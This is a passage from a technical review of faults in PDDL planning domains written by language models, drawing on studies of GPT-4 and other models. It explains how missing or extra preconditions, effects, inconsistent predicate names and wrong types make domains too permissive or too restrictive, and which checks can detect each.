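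A planner's failure to return a plan does not by itself identify the cause. Gong and colleagues call every such failure a "solver error", whether the planner could not parse the file or could not reach the goal. Most errors in their experiments were solver errors, but this does not show that syntax was the main obstacle, as they conclude, because the category includes unreachable goals and their own inspection found bad goals behind most of the failures. Huang and Zhang's solvability score has the same limitation, because a file with a misspelt keyword and a file with an over-constrained action both count as unsolvable.

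Planners distinguish some kinds of failure. *Exit Codes*, a page in the documentation of a planner based on Fast Downward, lists separate codes for a provably unsolvable task, a search that ended without a solution, a search that ran out of time and a search that ran out of memory. L2P, a Python library for building PDDL files with language models, defines the same codes for the results it receives from Fast Downward, but none of the codes identifies an action or a literal.

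Exit codes also do not always distinguish a proof that no plan exists from a failure to find one. In 2013, a developer of Fast Downward proposed one code for tasks that are "provably" unsolvable and another for when incomplete algorithms, which can miss existing plans, find none. According to *Exit Codes*, only one search method currently uses the first code. In *Newbe question about searches*, Trappmann (2021) described running a series of searches on a puzzle he knew was solvable. Several ended with the code for an unsuccessful search and the message that the planner had completely explored the state space, yet later searches found plans. He guessed that the message applied only to the search settings he had used.

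A timeout is even weaker evidence, because a correct domain can also cause one. With three blocks, the planner can quickly visit every reachable state and establish that no plan exists. The number of states grows rapidly with the number of objects, so the same fault may cause a timeout on a larger problem.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert point out that independent tools routinely verify plans, but that no such check existed for a planner's claim that a task is unsolvable. They devised certificates of unsolvability that a separate program can verify efficiently. A verified certificate proves that the task as written has no plan, but the PDDL files may still contain errors.

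An analysis of unreachable facts sometimes gives a better clue to the error. When `unstack` fails to add `(clear ?y)`, the delete relaxation never reaches six facts: `(clear a)`, `(holding a)`, `(on b a)` and the three facts that put `a` on a block. The other five all depend on `(clear a)`, so someone reading the list can work back to ask which action should have made `a` clear. But when `stack` wrongly requires `(ontable ?y)`, the relaxation reaches both goal facts, because it never removes `(ontable b)` after the hand lifts `b`. The analysis then reports nothing suspicious, even though the real problem has no solution.

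### Hidden restrictive faults and visible permissive ones

The contrast between the two kinds of fault therefore has exceptions in both directions. A restrictive fault goes undetected if the test problem does not need the lost behaviour, as with an over-constrained `stack` and a goal of only two blocks, or if the planner can find a way around the fault. Suppose a robot has two arms, but the model's action for opening a fridge requires both grippers to be empty. A robot that arrives with a mug in one hand can put it down, open the fridge and pick the mug up again. This plan is two steps longer than necessary but correct, and VAL accepts it with the reference domain too. Only someone who knows that a shorter plan should exist would notice the fault.

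A permissive fault becomes visible when a person recognises an impossible step in the plan, or when a robot or simulator tries to carry the plan out. Anyone who draws the final state will see the ring of blocks, but a plan with dozens of actions is harder to judge. An odd step is also not always a fault. In the household domain of Guan and colleagues, the planner sometimes placed a knife on a toaster when no task called for the knife, which was unusual but physically possible. Guan and colleagues also warn that people may certify an incorrect domain by mistake, since they remain responsible for verifying it.

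Executing a plan can reveal errors without relying on a reader's judgement. Gong and colleagues call it a "simulation error" when the planner finds a plan but one of its actions fails in the simulated house, for instance because the robot tries to walk through a closed door. The simulator's original messages were often as vague as "Nothing happens", so the researchers wrote more specific ones, such as one explaining that the door is closed. The simulator serves as a reference domain, but it tests only the steps in the plan, so faults that no plan exposes can remain even when runs succeed.

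Whether a planner uses a permissive fault depends partly on cost. Suppose a planner guarantees the cheapest plan, and compare the cheapest correct plan with the cheapest plan that relies on the fault:

- If the plan that relies on the fault is cheaper, the planner always returns a wrong plan. This happens in the problem above when `pick-up` lacks `(clear ?x)`.
- If they cost the same, the result depends on how the planner breaks ties. This happens when `pick-up` lacks `(not (handempty))`.
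- If the correct plan is cheaper, the fault has no effect on the result. With the goal reduced to `(on b c)`, the planner picks up b and stacks it on c, and the missing `(clear ?x)` never matters.

This follows from the definitions, but how often such shortcuts occur depends on the domain and the test problems. A planner without a guarantee may return the correct plan in the first case and a wrong one in the third. So even if a test with one planner succeeds, another planner may still return a wrong plan from the same files.

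### Working back from a plan to the fault

In an appendix, Guan and colleagues outline how a user without specialised tools could locate a fault. They expect users to catch some errors by reading an English translation of the schemas. Other errors will show up only during planning, because people may not think of a constraint until they see a plan that violates it. The steps after that depend on whether the planner found a plan.

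If the planner finds no plan, the user suggests one that should work, though it need not be the shortest. The validator replays this plan in the domain the language model wrote and stops at the first step with an unmet precondition. The user then sees that precondition and the schemas of all actions up to that step, translated into English. The validator can locate the failure because the plan comes from a person and not from the model's domain.

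The earlier actions matter because the step that fails is not always the faulty one. When `unstack` does not add `(clear ?y)`, the correct six-action plan runs until its fifth step, `(pick-up a)`, and stops because `(clear a)` is false. `pick-up` is written correctly, but the first step, `(unstack c a)`, should have added `(clear a)` when it took `c` off `a`.

If every step of the user's plan runs in the replay but the goal does not hold, an action may lack an add effect or the goal itself may be wrong. If the plan is valid, the files allow a solution and the planner failed to find one.

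Guan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with GPT-4's action for slicing food. They say it requires the food to be both on a cutting board and directly on a piece of furniture, which is impossible. The schema printed in the appendix instead requires the food and the board each to be on the furniture, but does not require the food to be on the board. A planner could therefore produce a plan that slices an apple lying next to the board. A user's plan that puts the apple on the board before slicing it would still reveal the wrong precondition, because the apple would no longer be directly on the furniture.

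However, the replay would reveal another fault first. The uncorrected action for putting an object on a small receptacle requires the object to be both on the furniture and held by the robot, so the replay would stop before any slicing. The validator stops at the first unmet precondition, so the user has to correct that fault and replay the plan to find the next one.

In the second case, the user rejects the plan or it fails in the real environment. Guan and colleagues say that the action that failed, or an earlier one, is then typically missing a precondition or effect. In the four-action plan, the failing step is `(pick-up a)`, and `pick-up` itself lacks the precondition. In the plan where the hand holds two blocks, the failing step is `(unstack c a)`, but `unstack` is correct and the error is in the preceding `pick-up`, which did not delete `(handempty)`.

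This search is less mechanical because the validator has no unmet precondition to report. The user must recognise that a step is impossible and work out which literal missing from the file would have prevented it. Guan and colleagues present the whole procedure as a starting point and did not test it. In their experiments, experts found the errors by reading the schemas.

*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, by Lin, Grastien and Bercher, describes a program that takes a flawed domain and a valid plan that the domain wrongly rejects, and repairs the domain so that the plan becomes a solution. A valid plan can't reveal a missing precondition, because leaving out a precondition doesn't make the domain reject the plan.

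The table below shows which of the main faults each of four checks can detect, for domains with positive preconditions and goals. It omits validating a planner's plan against the same model-written files the planner used, because that check succeeds whatever the fault.

| Fault | Parser | Planner with the written files | User's correct plan, replayed in the written files | Planner's plan, replayed in the reference files |
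|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or type of arguments | Usually a specific error message | Usually stops before searching | Usually not possible | No plan to replay |
| Missing precondition | Nothing | Finds a plan, perhaps a wrong one | Passes | Fails if the plan takes a forbidden step |
| Missing delete effect | Nothing | Finds a plan, perhaps a wrong one | Passes | Fails if the plan relies on the stale fact |
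| Extra precondition | Nothing | No plan, a timeout or a longer plan; no sign if the problem does not need the lost behaviour | Stops at the over-constrained action, if the plan violates the extra condition | Passes if there is a plan |
| Missing add effect or extra delete effect | Nothing | Same as for an extra precondition | Stops at a later action or misses the goal, if the plan needs the fact | Passes if there is a plan |
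| Swapped arguments | Error only if their types differ | No plan, or a plan that may be wrong | May stop or miss the goal | Fails if the plan is wrong |
| Wrong initial state or goal | Nothing, if names and types match | No plan, or a plan for a different task | May stop or miss the goal | Fails if the plan does not solve the reference problem |

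## Faults that experts found by reading model-written actions

Someone who knows what an action should do can find a missing precondition by reading the schema, without needing a plan or a reference domain. Guan and colleagues had experts read and correct every action their models wrote. Huang and Zhang mostly read samples from failed runs, as did Gong and colleagues. Failed runs are a poor place to look for faults that make an action too permissive.

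### Fifty-nine errors in 41 actions

Guan and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023, so their error counts are not a guide to current models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote actions for three domains. A robot does chores in Household, trucks and planes carry packages in Logistics, and a robot changes a flat tyre in Tyreworld. Graduate students who knew PDDL marked and corrected the actions, and each annotation counted as one error.

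| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals after correction | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | 218+ |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | 94+ |

A plus sign means the output was too noisy for an exact count. Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors, but the total excludes simple mistakes, such as name clashes, that the researchers' scripts caught.

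GPT-4 made about one error for every five parameters and literals in Household and one for every 27 in each of the other domains. Logistics and Tyreworld come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen published versions in training. The researchers set up Household themselves and gave it stricter physical constraints than similar benchmarks have.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's actions were much worse. Its action for moving between pieces of furniture did not delete the robot's old position, so the robot would count as being everywhere it had been. Its action for loosening a nut required the wrench to be both in the robot's hand and in a container. It also required a wheel that was not deflated, although the domain is about changing flat tyres.

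The number of annotations measures how much editing a domain needed, not how much harm its errors would do. The paper's appendix marks functional errors in yellow and minor ones in green. One minor error is requiring `(pickupable ?o)` when the action already requires the robot to be holding the object. The experts also left some useless literals unmarked. For example, GPT-4's action for driving a truck adds a fact called `move-packages`, which is meant to move the truck's contents along with it, but the loading and unloading actions never test this fact.

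In a second experiment on Household, GPT-4 received only minimal descriptions and made about 45 errors. The experts had fewer stated constraints to check the actions against and judged only whether the preconditions and effects connected the actions correctly, so this count does not mean that less detail helped.

### The errors by type and direction

Guan and colleagues separate syntax errors from factual ones but do not count the factual errors by type. The table below sorts 43 of the annotations in their appendix by type. It covers the annotations on twelve Household actions and all those on Logistics and Tyreworld. This writer did the sorting and did not select the annotations at random. The table includes five annotations for Tyreworld, although the paper counts four. The last column assumes that the other actions in the domain are correct.

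| Fault | Annotations | Effect on the set of valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 15 | Too permissive |
| Missing delete effect | 1 | Too permissive |
| Extra precondition | 8 | Too restrictive |
| Missing add effect | 3 | Too restrictive |
| Wrong precondition in place of the right one | 4 | Either direction, or both |
| Redundant precondition | 7 | None |
| Wrong parameter type | 3 | Depends on the objects in the problem |
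| Syntax error | 2 | The parser should reject the file |

In this sample, sixteen annotations concern faults that allow too much and eleven concern faults that allow too little. A parser and a planner would have reported none of the faults that allow too much.

Five of the seven redundant preconditions are the same mistake. GPT-4 required that an object not be stacked on another one, but the experts wanted this condition to apply only to objects that can be stacked. An object that cannot be stacked always meets the condition anyway.

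Some of the extra preconditions exclude things the description explicitly allowed. The action for wiping a surface requires the surface to be flat and suitable for manipulating objects, but the description gives mirrors and bathtubs as examples of what the robot should be able to wipe. The action for emptying a vacuum cleaner requires an openable trash can, which rules out cans without lids.

### Conditions that appear only in the comments

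Nine of the fifteen missing preconditions would have specified what kind of object or place the action needs. GPT-4 wrote an English comment next to each parameter, and in all nine cases the comment names the right kind, but the planner does not use comments. In the action for heating food, for example, the comment on `?y` is "the microwave to use". The preconditions only require `?y` to be a closed piece of furniture or appliance that contains the food, so a kitchen cabinet also qualifies.

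The same thing happened with the pan, the stove burner, the blender, the cleaning cloth, the trash can, the vacuum cleaner and the two airports of a flight. The omission is harmless in the action for emptying a vacuum cleaner, because only a vacuum cleaner has a full dust bin. The wiping action, however, accepts any object that has been washed. The robot can also wash fruit, so a planner could have it wipe the table with a clean apple.

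The missing airports would change plans a great deal. Suppose a package has to go from an office in one city to a depot in another. The plane is at the second city's airport, the first city's truck is at the office and the second city's truck is at the airport. A correct plan takes ten actions:

- The plane flies to the first city.
- The truck there loads the package, drives to the airport and unloads it.
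- The plane loads the package, flies back and unloads it.
- The second truck loads the package, drives to the depot and unloads it.

In GPT-4's version, the plane can fly to any location in another city. It flies to the office, loads the package, flies to the depot and unloads it, which takes four actions. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will always choose such a plan.

GPT-4 evidently had the information it needed, since it wrote the word "airport" next to both parameters, but it didn't turn the word into a literal. This may be partly because the prompt fixed the list of object types, so any narrower kind of object needed its own predicate. GPT-4 created predicates for knives and cutting boards but not for microwaves or airports.

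This also affects how people should review such domains, because the English translation of a schema draws on the comments. A user who reads that `?y` is "the microwave to use" may reasonably assume that the action works only with a microwave.

### Conditions that the description left out

Five of the remaining missing preconditions concern objects with something on top of them. The robot should pick an object up from a piece of furniture only if nothing is stacked on that object, but GPT-4's schema does not require this. GPT-4 already had a suitable predicate, `object-clear`, so Guan and colleagues attribute the mistake to a shallow understanding of how actions affect each other.

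The wording of the descriptions may also explain why GPT-4 left out the condition that nothing be on top of the object. The user's notes did not mention that condition. In all five cases they did say that the object should not be on top of something else, and GPT-4 included that.

The one forgotten delete effect in the tally fits the same pattern. According to the experts, the robot can no longer pick up food after mashing it. The notes for mashing do not mention this, and GPT-4's action leaves the food pickupable. The notes for heating food include the equivalent rule, and GPT-4 correctly wrote `(not (pickupable ?x))` for that action.

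GPT-4 did not always follow the notes, though. According to the notes, the blender is off before and after mashing, but the schema requires `(appliance-on ?b)`, so a robot would have to switch the blender on before mashing anything. As a result, the intended plan is invalid in the written domain, and a plan that the experts would reject is valid.

A failed plan can show that a condition is missing, but a reader who compares the schema with the comments and the prompt can also form an idea of why. If the omission starts in the description, the description needs to be improved, while a condition that appears only in a comment could perhaps be found by checking each comment against the literals. These explanations remain guesses, because nobody varied the notes to see whether the errors went away.

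### Faults that hide other faults

An action with several faults can behave differently from what any one fault would suggest. If book 1 is on top of book 2 on a table, the robot can pull out book 2 and leave book 1 behind, because the pick-up action ignores stacked objects. However, the action for putting an object down on furniture requires the object to be clear. The experts marked this condition as unnecessary because an object in the gripper should never have anything on it.

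In GPT-4's domain, book 2 is still not clear when the robot holds it. The robot cannot put it on an empty shelf, so the faulty pick-up would not help a planner move it there. Deleting only the unnecessary condition would make the shortcut work.

Impossible preconditions can hide permissive faults more completely. Unlike the printed schema for slicing food, discussed earlier, the microwave action really does require the food to be in two places at once: in a small receptacle, such as a plate, and directly in the microwave. Putting food on a plate deletes the fact that the food is directly on or in the furniture, so the robot can never heat food that it has just put on a plate. The schema for mashing has the same problem, because it requires the food to be both in the blender and directly on the furniture.

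Suppose the user asks for a hot meal. The planner finds no plan because of the impossible condition, which the user then finds and deletes. The planner now succeeds, but the schema still doesn't require a microwave, so the plan may heat the meal in a cabinet. This second fault had no effect until the user repaired the first, and it doesn't cause a planning failure that would alert the user.

In Tyreworld, one restrictive fault hides another. GPT-4's action for unfastening a hub requires the robot to be holding the nut while the nut is still on the hub. Since this is impossible, no wheel can be removed and no plan exists for changing a tyre. The action also omits the effect that would put the nut in the robot's hand. Deleting the bad precondition lets the robot remove the wheel, but the robot then lacks the nut it needs to refasten the hub. Unless there is a spare nut, the planner still finds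 no plan for the complete job.

Contradictory effects were rare. Guan and colleagues report that GPT-4's action for mashing food both deleted and added the fact that the food is in its receptacle. The schema in their appendix has no such pair and uses a different predicate for containment, so the example may come from another run. The contradiction is harmless because PDDL normally applies deletions before additions, which leaves the food in the blender, as the notes specify.

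### Failed runs in Blocksworld and Logistics

Huang and Zhang tested models on different kinds of descriptions. Their "heavily templated" descriptions state every precondition and effect almost word for word. The "natural" ones give general rules, such as that the arm can move only the top block of a stack, so the model must work out what each action needs. Each of the 100 natural problems in a domain has its own wording, and the models wrote a separate domain file for each.

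The researchers drew 20 random failures for each model and domain and recorded the errors in the files. A failure means that the planner found no plan or that its plan was wrong. For the natural descriptions, the table gives the number of failures, out of 20, that had each error. One failure can have several errors.

| Error | Blocksworld, GPT-4o mini | Blocksworld, GPT-4o | Logistics, GPT-4o mini | Logistics, GPT-4o |
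|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Error of meaning in the problem file | 19 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong precondition | 11 | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| Wrong effect | 18 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| Missing predicate | 19 | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Missing action | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Missing parameter | 2 | 0 | 17 | 9 |

When GPT-4o failed in Blocksworld, its actions were usually right and the error was in the initial state or the goal. In Logistics, which has more types and actions, it got at least one precondition wrong in 17 of 20 failures. Syntax errors were a small part of the problem for both GPT models, but the two Llama models made them in every case the researchers sampled, often by writing `preconditions` instead of PDDL's `precondition`.

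The table does not separate permissive faults from restrictive ones, because "wrong precondition" covers missing, extra and mistaken conditions. Only the examples show which kind a fault is. In one, an `unstack` action does not make the lower block clear, which is the same restrictive fault as in the earlier three-block example.

Another is the open models' `stack` action with swapped parameters. It can produce a wrong plan if the model swapped both preconditions, so that `(stack ?x ?y)` requires `(clear ?x)` and `(holding ?y)`. In the three-block problem used earlier, where c starts on a, if the only goal is to have b on c, the planner can return `(unstack c a)`, `(stack b c)`. Under the written domain, `(on b c)` is true after the second step, although c is still in the hand and b has never left the table. The correct plan, `(pick-up b)`, `(stack b c)`, also has two actions, so the wrong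 plan's length wouldn't alert a user to the error.

Vague descriptions cause some bad actions, but GPT-4o also made errors when the description stated every precondition and effect. The researchers gave it such descriptions for a version of Blocksworld in which nonsense words replace all the names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". GPT-4o solved 70 of these problems correctly, compared with 89 when the same kind of description used the ordinary names. Of its 20 sampled failures, 13 had a wrong precondition and 14 a wrong effect, while none had a semantic error in the problem file.

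Less explicit descriptions seem to produce more plans that are wrong without any sign of failure. In natural Blocksworld, GPT-4o had 64 solvable cases and 60 correct ones, but in Logistics it had 20 solvable cases and only 2 correct ones. The change is clearest in DeepSeek-R1's results on Logistics. With heavily templated descriptions, 64 cases were solvable and all were correct. With natural descriptions, the planner still found plans for 51 cases, but only 9 were correct. Huang and Zhang did not annotate DeepSeek-R1's failures, so the fault could lie in its actions, its problem files or both.

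### Faults in runs that succeed

A random sample of failures consists mostly of runs without a plan. The planner found no plan in 36 of GPT-4o's 40 failures on natural Blocksworld problems and a wrong plan in the other 4, so a sample of 20 would contain two wrong plans on average. The same calculation gives between two and four for each of the other three columns in the table above. Such samples therefore contain many syntax errors, bad problem files and restrictive faults, all of which can stop the planner. Permissive faults appear in the sample when they lead to a wrong plan or occur alongside another fault that caused the failure.

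The sample also leaves out GPT-4o's 60 successful runs. Each had its own domain file, any of which could lack a precondition that its problem never tested. The error table therefore shows only how often errors occurred in failed runs, not how often GPT-4o wrote a permissive action overall.

Gong and colleagues examined 27 errors from o3-mini's failed runs in simulated houses. About a third were slips in syntax or typing, and another third were wrong preconditions or effects. The rest were mistakes in the problem file, which the researchers call the dominant source of error, although these made up only about a third of the total. One model-written action for putting an object down lacked the precondition `(holding ?o)`, so a planner could place an object that the robot had never picked up.

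All 27 errors also remained after the model had received error messages and revised its files. The count excludes faults that the simulator exposed and the model fixed. It also excludes faults that were never exposed, which the researchers note can remain in the domain file after a successful run. In one of their examples, a flaw in the first domain file was discovered only much later in the run.

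They also provide a little direct evidence from a game where the player looks for a coin in a set of rooms. They took ten domain files at random from o3-mini's successful runs, intending to reuse them, but found on inspection that only three were complete. Five lacked the player's location in the action for opening a door, and two did not account for closed doors in the action for moving. The player had still found the coin with all seven incomplete files.

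The researchers then kept each file fixed for ten new trials, in which the model wrote only the problem file. The complete files led to success in 20 of 30 trials and the incomplete ones in 28 of 70. Three complete files are too few for a firm comparison, and Gong and colleagues had expected a larger difference. None of the seven omissions had prevented success in the original runs, so a study that sampled only failures would have missed all of them.

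## Inconsistent predicate names and mismatched types

The actions in a PDDL domain affect one another only through the facts they share. `pick-up` makes `stack` possible because it adds exactly the fact that `stack` requires. If a language model writes the two actions separately, it may name this fact differently in each, and both schemas can still look correct on their own:

```
(:action pick-up
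  :parameters (?x - block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (in-hand ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))

(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y - block)
  :precondition (and (clear ?y) (holding ?x))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (clear ?y)) (not (holding ?x))))
```

The file parses as long as it declares both `in-hand` and `holding`. Suppose `put-down` also uses `in-hand` and `unstack` also uses `holding`. A block lifted from the table can then only go back to the table, and a block taken off another block can only go onto a block. In the earlier problem, where c starts on a, the planner reaches 5 states instead of 22 and finds no plan for putting a on b and b on c. It still finds the correct two-step plan for putting c on b, so a test with that goal would not reveal the fault.

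Two names for one fact can also make a domain too permissive. In the action below, the robot's position is `robot-at`, but the delete effect calls it `at-robot`:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - room)
  :precondition (robot-at ?from)
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (at-robot ?from))))
```

The delete effect removes a fact that was never true, so the robot's old position remains in the state. If the robot starts in the hall and has to fetch a cup from the kitchen and put it down in the hall, the planner can leave out the trip back, because the robot still counts as being in the hall. This plan has three steps instead of four, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return it.

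A different predicate name is harmless if every action and the problem file use it. If a stray name appears in only one place and its predicate is false in the initial state, the consequence depends on where the name appears. As before, the last column applies only if the other preconditions and the goal contain no negation.

| Position of the stray name | What happens | Direction |
|---|---|---|
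| Positive precondition | The action is never applicable | Too restrictive |
| Negative precondition | The condition always holds, as if it were missing | Too permissive |
| Add effect | The fact that other actions need stays false | Too restrictive |
| Delete effect | The fact that should disappear stays true | Too permissive |

### Keeping one vocabulary

Guan and colleagues try to prevent such splits with the growing predicate list and the second pass described earlier, which let the model reuse names it has created. But if the first pass produces two names for one fact, the second pass shows the model both, and no later step merges them.

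GPT-4's most common syntax error in these experiments was to label a predicate as new when its name was already on the list. Often it had only put an existing predicate under the wrong heading. In other cases it reused the name with a different type. For example, the list contained `cutting-board` for a household object, and GPT-4 introduced `cutting-board` again for a small receptacle. PDDL does not allow one name to have two signatures, and the prompt stated this rule.

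The researchers' scripts caught these clashes, but the error recurred during corrections. When GPT-4 repaired the action for heating food in a pan, it correctly switched to the existing predicate `object-in` but declared it as a new predicate, so the script had to send another message.

That message instructs the model to reuse existing predicates where possible and otherwise to choose a different name. A new name always removes the clash, but if the model should have reused the old predicate, the domain now has two names for one fact and the script reports no error.

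GPT-4's vocabulary for Household contains several parallel names, such as `opened` for furniture and `opened-receptacle` for lunch boxes, because the two kinds of object have different types. This is harmless if each action uses the right one. But in the action for taking an object out of a small receptacle, GPT-4 applied `openable`, its predicate for furniture, to the receptacle. VAL can report this error because the types differ. In an untyped domain, `(not (openable ?z))` would have been true of every lunch box.

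Another pair is `food-heated`, for food from the microwave, and `food-heated-pan`, for food from the stove. The experts did not mark this as an error, and the corrected pan action still uses `food-heated-pan`. If a request for a hot pizza becomes the goal `(food-heated pizza)`, no plan can reach it in a kitchen with only a stove.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the predicates in advance. Oswald and colleagues list the allowed predicates in the prompt, as does *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025). This only works if someone knows the right predicates before the model starts. Like Guan and colleagues, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead keep a running list of predicates in *SPAR*, a project on planning for drones. The stated aim of the list in *SPAR* is to reduce redundant and inconsistent names.

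A program can also rename predicates automatically. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a vision-language model proposes the predicates. When it uses `Clear` for both a jug and a table, the parser renames them `Clear0` and `Clear1`. Each predicate then has one type signature, but an action that should work with any clear surface now needs a separate version for each predicate.

### One name with two readings

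Actions can also use the same predicate name but reverse its arguments. One action treats `(on ?x ?y)` as "x is on y" and another as "y is on x". As with names, consistency matters more than which order is chosen, but the predicate's declaration may not make clear which reading is right. The descriptions in *Text2World*, for example, explain `(conn ?x ?y)` only as a connection between two places.

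If `move` requires `(conn ?to ?from)` but the facts in the problem file follow the order `(conn ?from ?to)`, the error has no effect as long as every connection appears in both directions. On a one-way street, the robot can drive only the wrong way, so the domain is both too permissive and too restrictive. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) repairs PDDL with specialised model prompts, one of which includes a suggestion to consider whether `connected(a,b)` also requires `connected(b,a)`. Adding the reverse fact would make the robot's plans work again, but it would still let the robot drive the wrong way.

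The parser reports no error if a predicate is declared with too few arguments and used with the same number. GPT-4's predicate `(object-stacked ?x)` in the Household domain records that an object is on top of something, but not what is underneath. The unstacking action therefore accepts any second object on the same piece of furniture.

Suppose book 1 is on book 2 and a lamp is on a box, all on one table. The planner can "unstack" book 1 from the box. The box then counts as clear although the lamp is still on it, while book 2 still counts as covered. As a result, the robot can put another object on the box but not on book 2. The experts noted that the schema's preconditions and effects should both specify which object is on which.

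In Logistics, GPT-3.5-Turbo used `at` both for a truck at a location and for a package in a truck. The experts called this an incorrect predicate design. PDDL does allow one predicate to apply to several kinds of object if they share a parent type. In an example from Oswald and colleagues, `(at ?x - locatable ?y - place)` gives the position of anything locatable, and a separate predicate, `in`, records which truck a crate is in.

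### Types as preconditions

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) defines a type as a set of objects. One type is a subtype of another if all its objects also belong to the other. Grounding may replace a typed parameter only with an object of that type.

A parameter written `?to - airport` works like an untyped `?to` with the precondition `(airport ?to)` if the initial state lists the airports and the `airport` facts are static, meaning that no action changes them. Both versions allow the same plans because the extra ground actions in the untyped version are never applicable.

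The earlier results about preconditions therefore apply to types. A type that is too wide is a missing precondition, and one that is too narrow is an extra precondition. Take a small transport domain:

```
(:types vehicle location - object
        truck plane - vehicle
        airport depot - location)
(:predicates (at ?v - vehicle ?l - location))
```

A plane should fly only between airports, and a truck should be able to drive between any two locations. Each of these actions gets one thing wrong:

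```
; Clash: the arguments of "at" are reversed
(:action fly
  :parameters (?p - plane ?from ?to - airport)
  :precondition (at ?from ?p)
  :effect (and (at ?p ?to) (not (at ?p ?from))))

; Too wide: should be "airport"
(:action fly
  :parameters (?p - plane ?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (at ?p ?from)
  :effect (and (at ?p ?to) (not (at ?p ?from))))

; Too narrow: should be "location"
(:action drive
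  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - depot)
  :precondition (at ?t ?from)
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

A parser that checks types rejects reversed arguments, because an airport is not a vehicle. It accepts a type that is too wide, such as the one in GPT-4's Logistics domain that lets planes land at depots. It also accepts a type that is too narrow, such as one that keeps trucks away from airports. Trucks can then still deliver packages between two depots in one city, but a package can't be transferred from a truck to a plane.

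The parser checks an action's parameters against the types in the predicate declarations, so it catches more mistakes when those types are narrower. If the domain declared `(plane-at ?p - plane ?l - airport)`, a `fly` action that used this predicate with a parameter of type `location` for `?l` would not parse. If both arguments of `at` instead had the type `object`, an action that reversed them would parse.

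*Training the Orchestrator* has another repair prompt, with instructions for a model to give predicates more general types so that actions also work with subtypes. The prompt includes a warning against using `object` for everything. Widening a predicate's declared types removes a check that might have caught a mistake in an action's parameters. It does not by itself permit new actions, since grounding depends on those parameters.

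In GPT-4's action for slicing food, an overly broad type appeared alongside another error. GPT-4 gave the cutting board the type `householdObject`, although the prompt called it a special kind of receptacle. The robot still could not slice food on a chair, because the action also required `(cutting-board ?z)`. But the broad type clashed with `object-in`, the predicate for food in or on a receptacle, which accepts only the type `smallReceptacle`. The schema instead required the food to be directly on the furniture. The correction changed both the type and this requirement.

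GPT-4 also created a predicate `is-small-receptacle`, which duplicates the type `smallReceptacle`. Several actions require this predicate. If a problem file declares a plate as a `smallReceptacle` but omits `(is-small-receptacle plate)` from the initial state, those actions can't be applied to the plate.

### Type errors before and after correction

*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) records what a checker reported when nine models from 2025 or earlier wrote about 100 domains each. The prompts supplied the predicates. The paper compares writing the whole domain at once, writing one action at a time (NL2PDDL), and writing each action's parameters, preconditions and effects in separate steps (Gran2Plan). After a failed check, the model had up to three attempts to correct the file.

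Whether a parser reports a clash depends on the parser. The Python library that the researchers chose did not, on its own, detect name conflicts, wrong numbers of arguments or mismatched types in actions, so they added checks for them. They sort the errors into three groups:

- Syntax errors include malformed formulas and missing `:requirements`.
- Declaration errors are undeclared names, names declared twice and names that conflict, such as a type and a predicate with the same name.
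- "Semantic" errors are mismatched or missing types, wrong numbers of arguments, and cycles in the type hierarchy, where a type is its own ancestor.

None of the three groups includes errors of meaning in the sense used here, such as a forgotten precondition. The table shows the number of errors before and after the correction rounds.

| Procedure | Syntax | Declaration | Type and arity ("semantic") | Share of type and arity errors |
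|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain at once | 531 → 88 | 35 → 17 | 40 → 58 | 6.6% → 35.6% |
| One action at a time (NL2PDDL) | 175 → 43 | 105 → 10 | 35 → 40 | 11.1% → 43.0% |
| Parts of an action (Gran2Plan) | 203 → 42 | 113 → 9 | 33 → 31 | 9.5% → 37.8% |

In NL2PDDL, type and arity errors rise only from 35 to 40, but their share of the total grows from a ninth to more than two fifths because other errors fall from 280 to 53. Tantakoun and colleagues conclude that models recover well from syntax and declaration errors but struggle to repair type errors, especially mismatches and cycles.

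Part of this may have another explanation. The checker reports one problem at a time, so a syntax error can hide a type error further down. Before correction, 316 of the NL2PDDL domains failed the check and the figure shows 315 errors, or about one per failed domain. Some of the 40 errors at the end may have been in the files from the start and become visible only when the model repaired the syntax. After correction, there were 93 errors for 60 failed domains, so the before and after counts may not be fully comparable.

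The models rarely gave a predicate the wrong number of arguments, probably because the prompts included every predicate's signature. But name conflicts were frequent. Many reference domains have no types and use predicates such as `(place ?p)` or `(key ?k)` instead. The models often added a `:types` section anyway, and when a type's name clashed with a predicate's, they tended to invent another name rather than drop the type.

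In an example from the paper's correction prompt, an action for loading a truck has the parameters `?obj - obj` and `?truck - truck` and the preconditions `(OBJ ?obj)` and `(TRUCK ?truck)`. It also has the precondition `(at ?truck ?loc)`, which the checker rejects because `at` takes an `obj`, not a `truck`. Making `truck` a subtype of `obj` would fix this error. But a truck could then fill the parameter `?obj`, and only the precondition `(OBJ ?obj)` would prevent the planner from loading one truck into another. A model that deleted this seemingly redundant precondition would make the domain too permissive.

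### Fifteen consistency checks

Smirnov and colleagues had GPT-4 write the domain and problem together in JSON, then used a program to convert the result to PDDL, which prevents many PDDL syntax errors. Before the conversion, another program ran fifteen checks and returned each error to GPT-4 with suggestions for fixing it. The researchers ran this process five times on each of five domains. The percentages below are shares of all errors found.

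| Check | Share | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type use | 37.25 | Parameters whose types do not match the predicate's definition |
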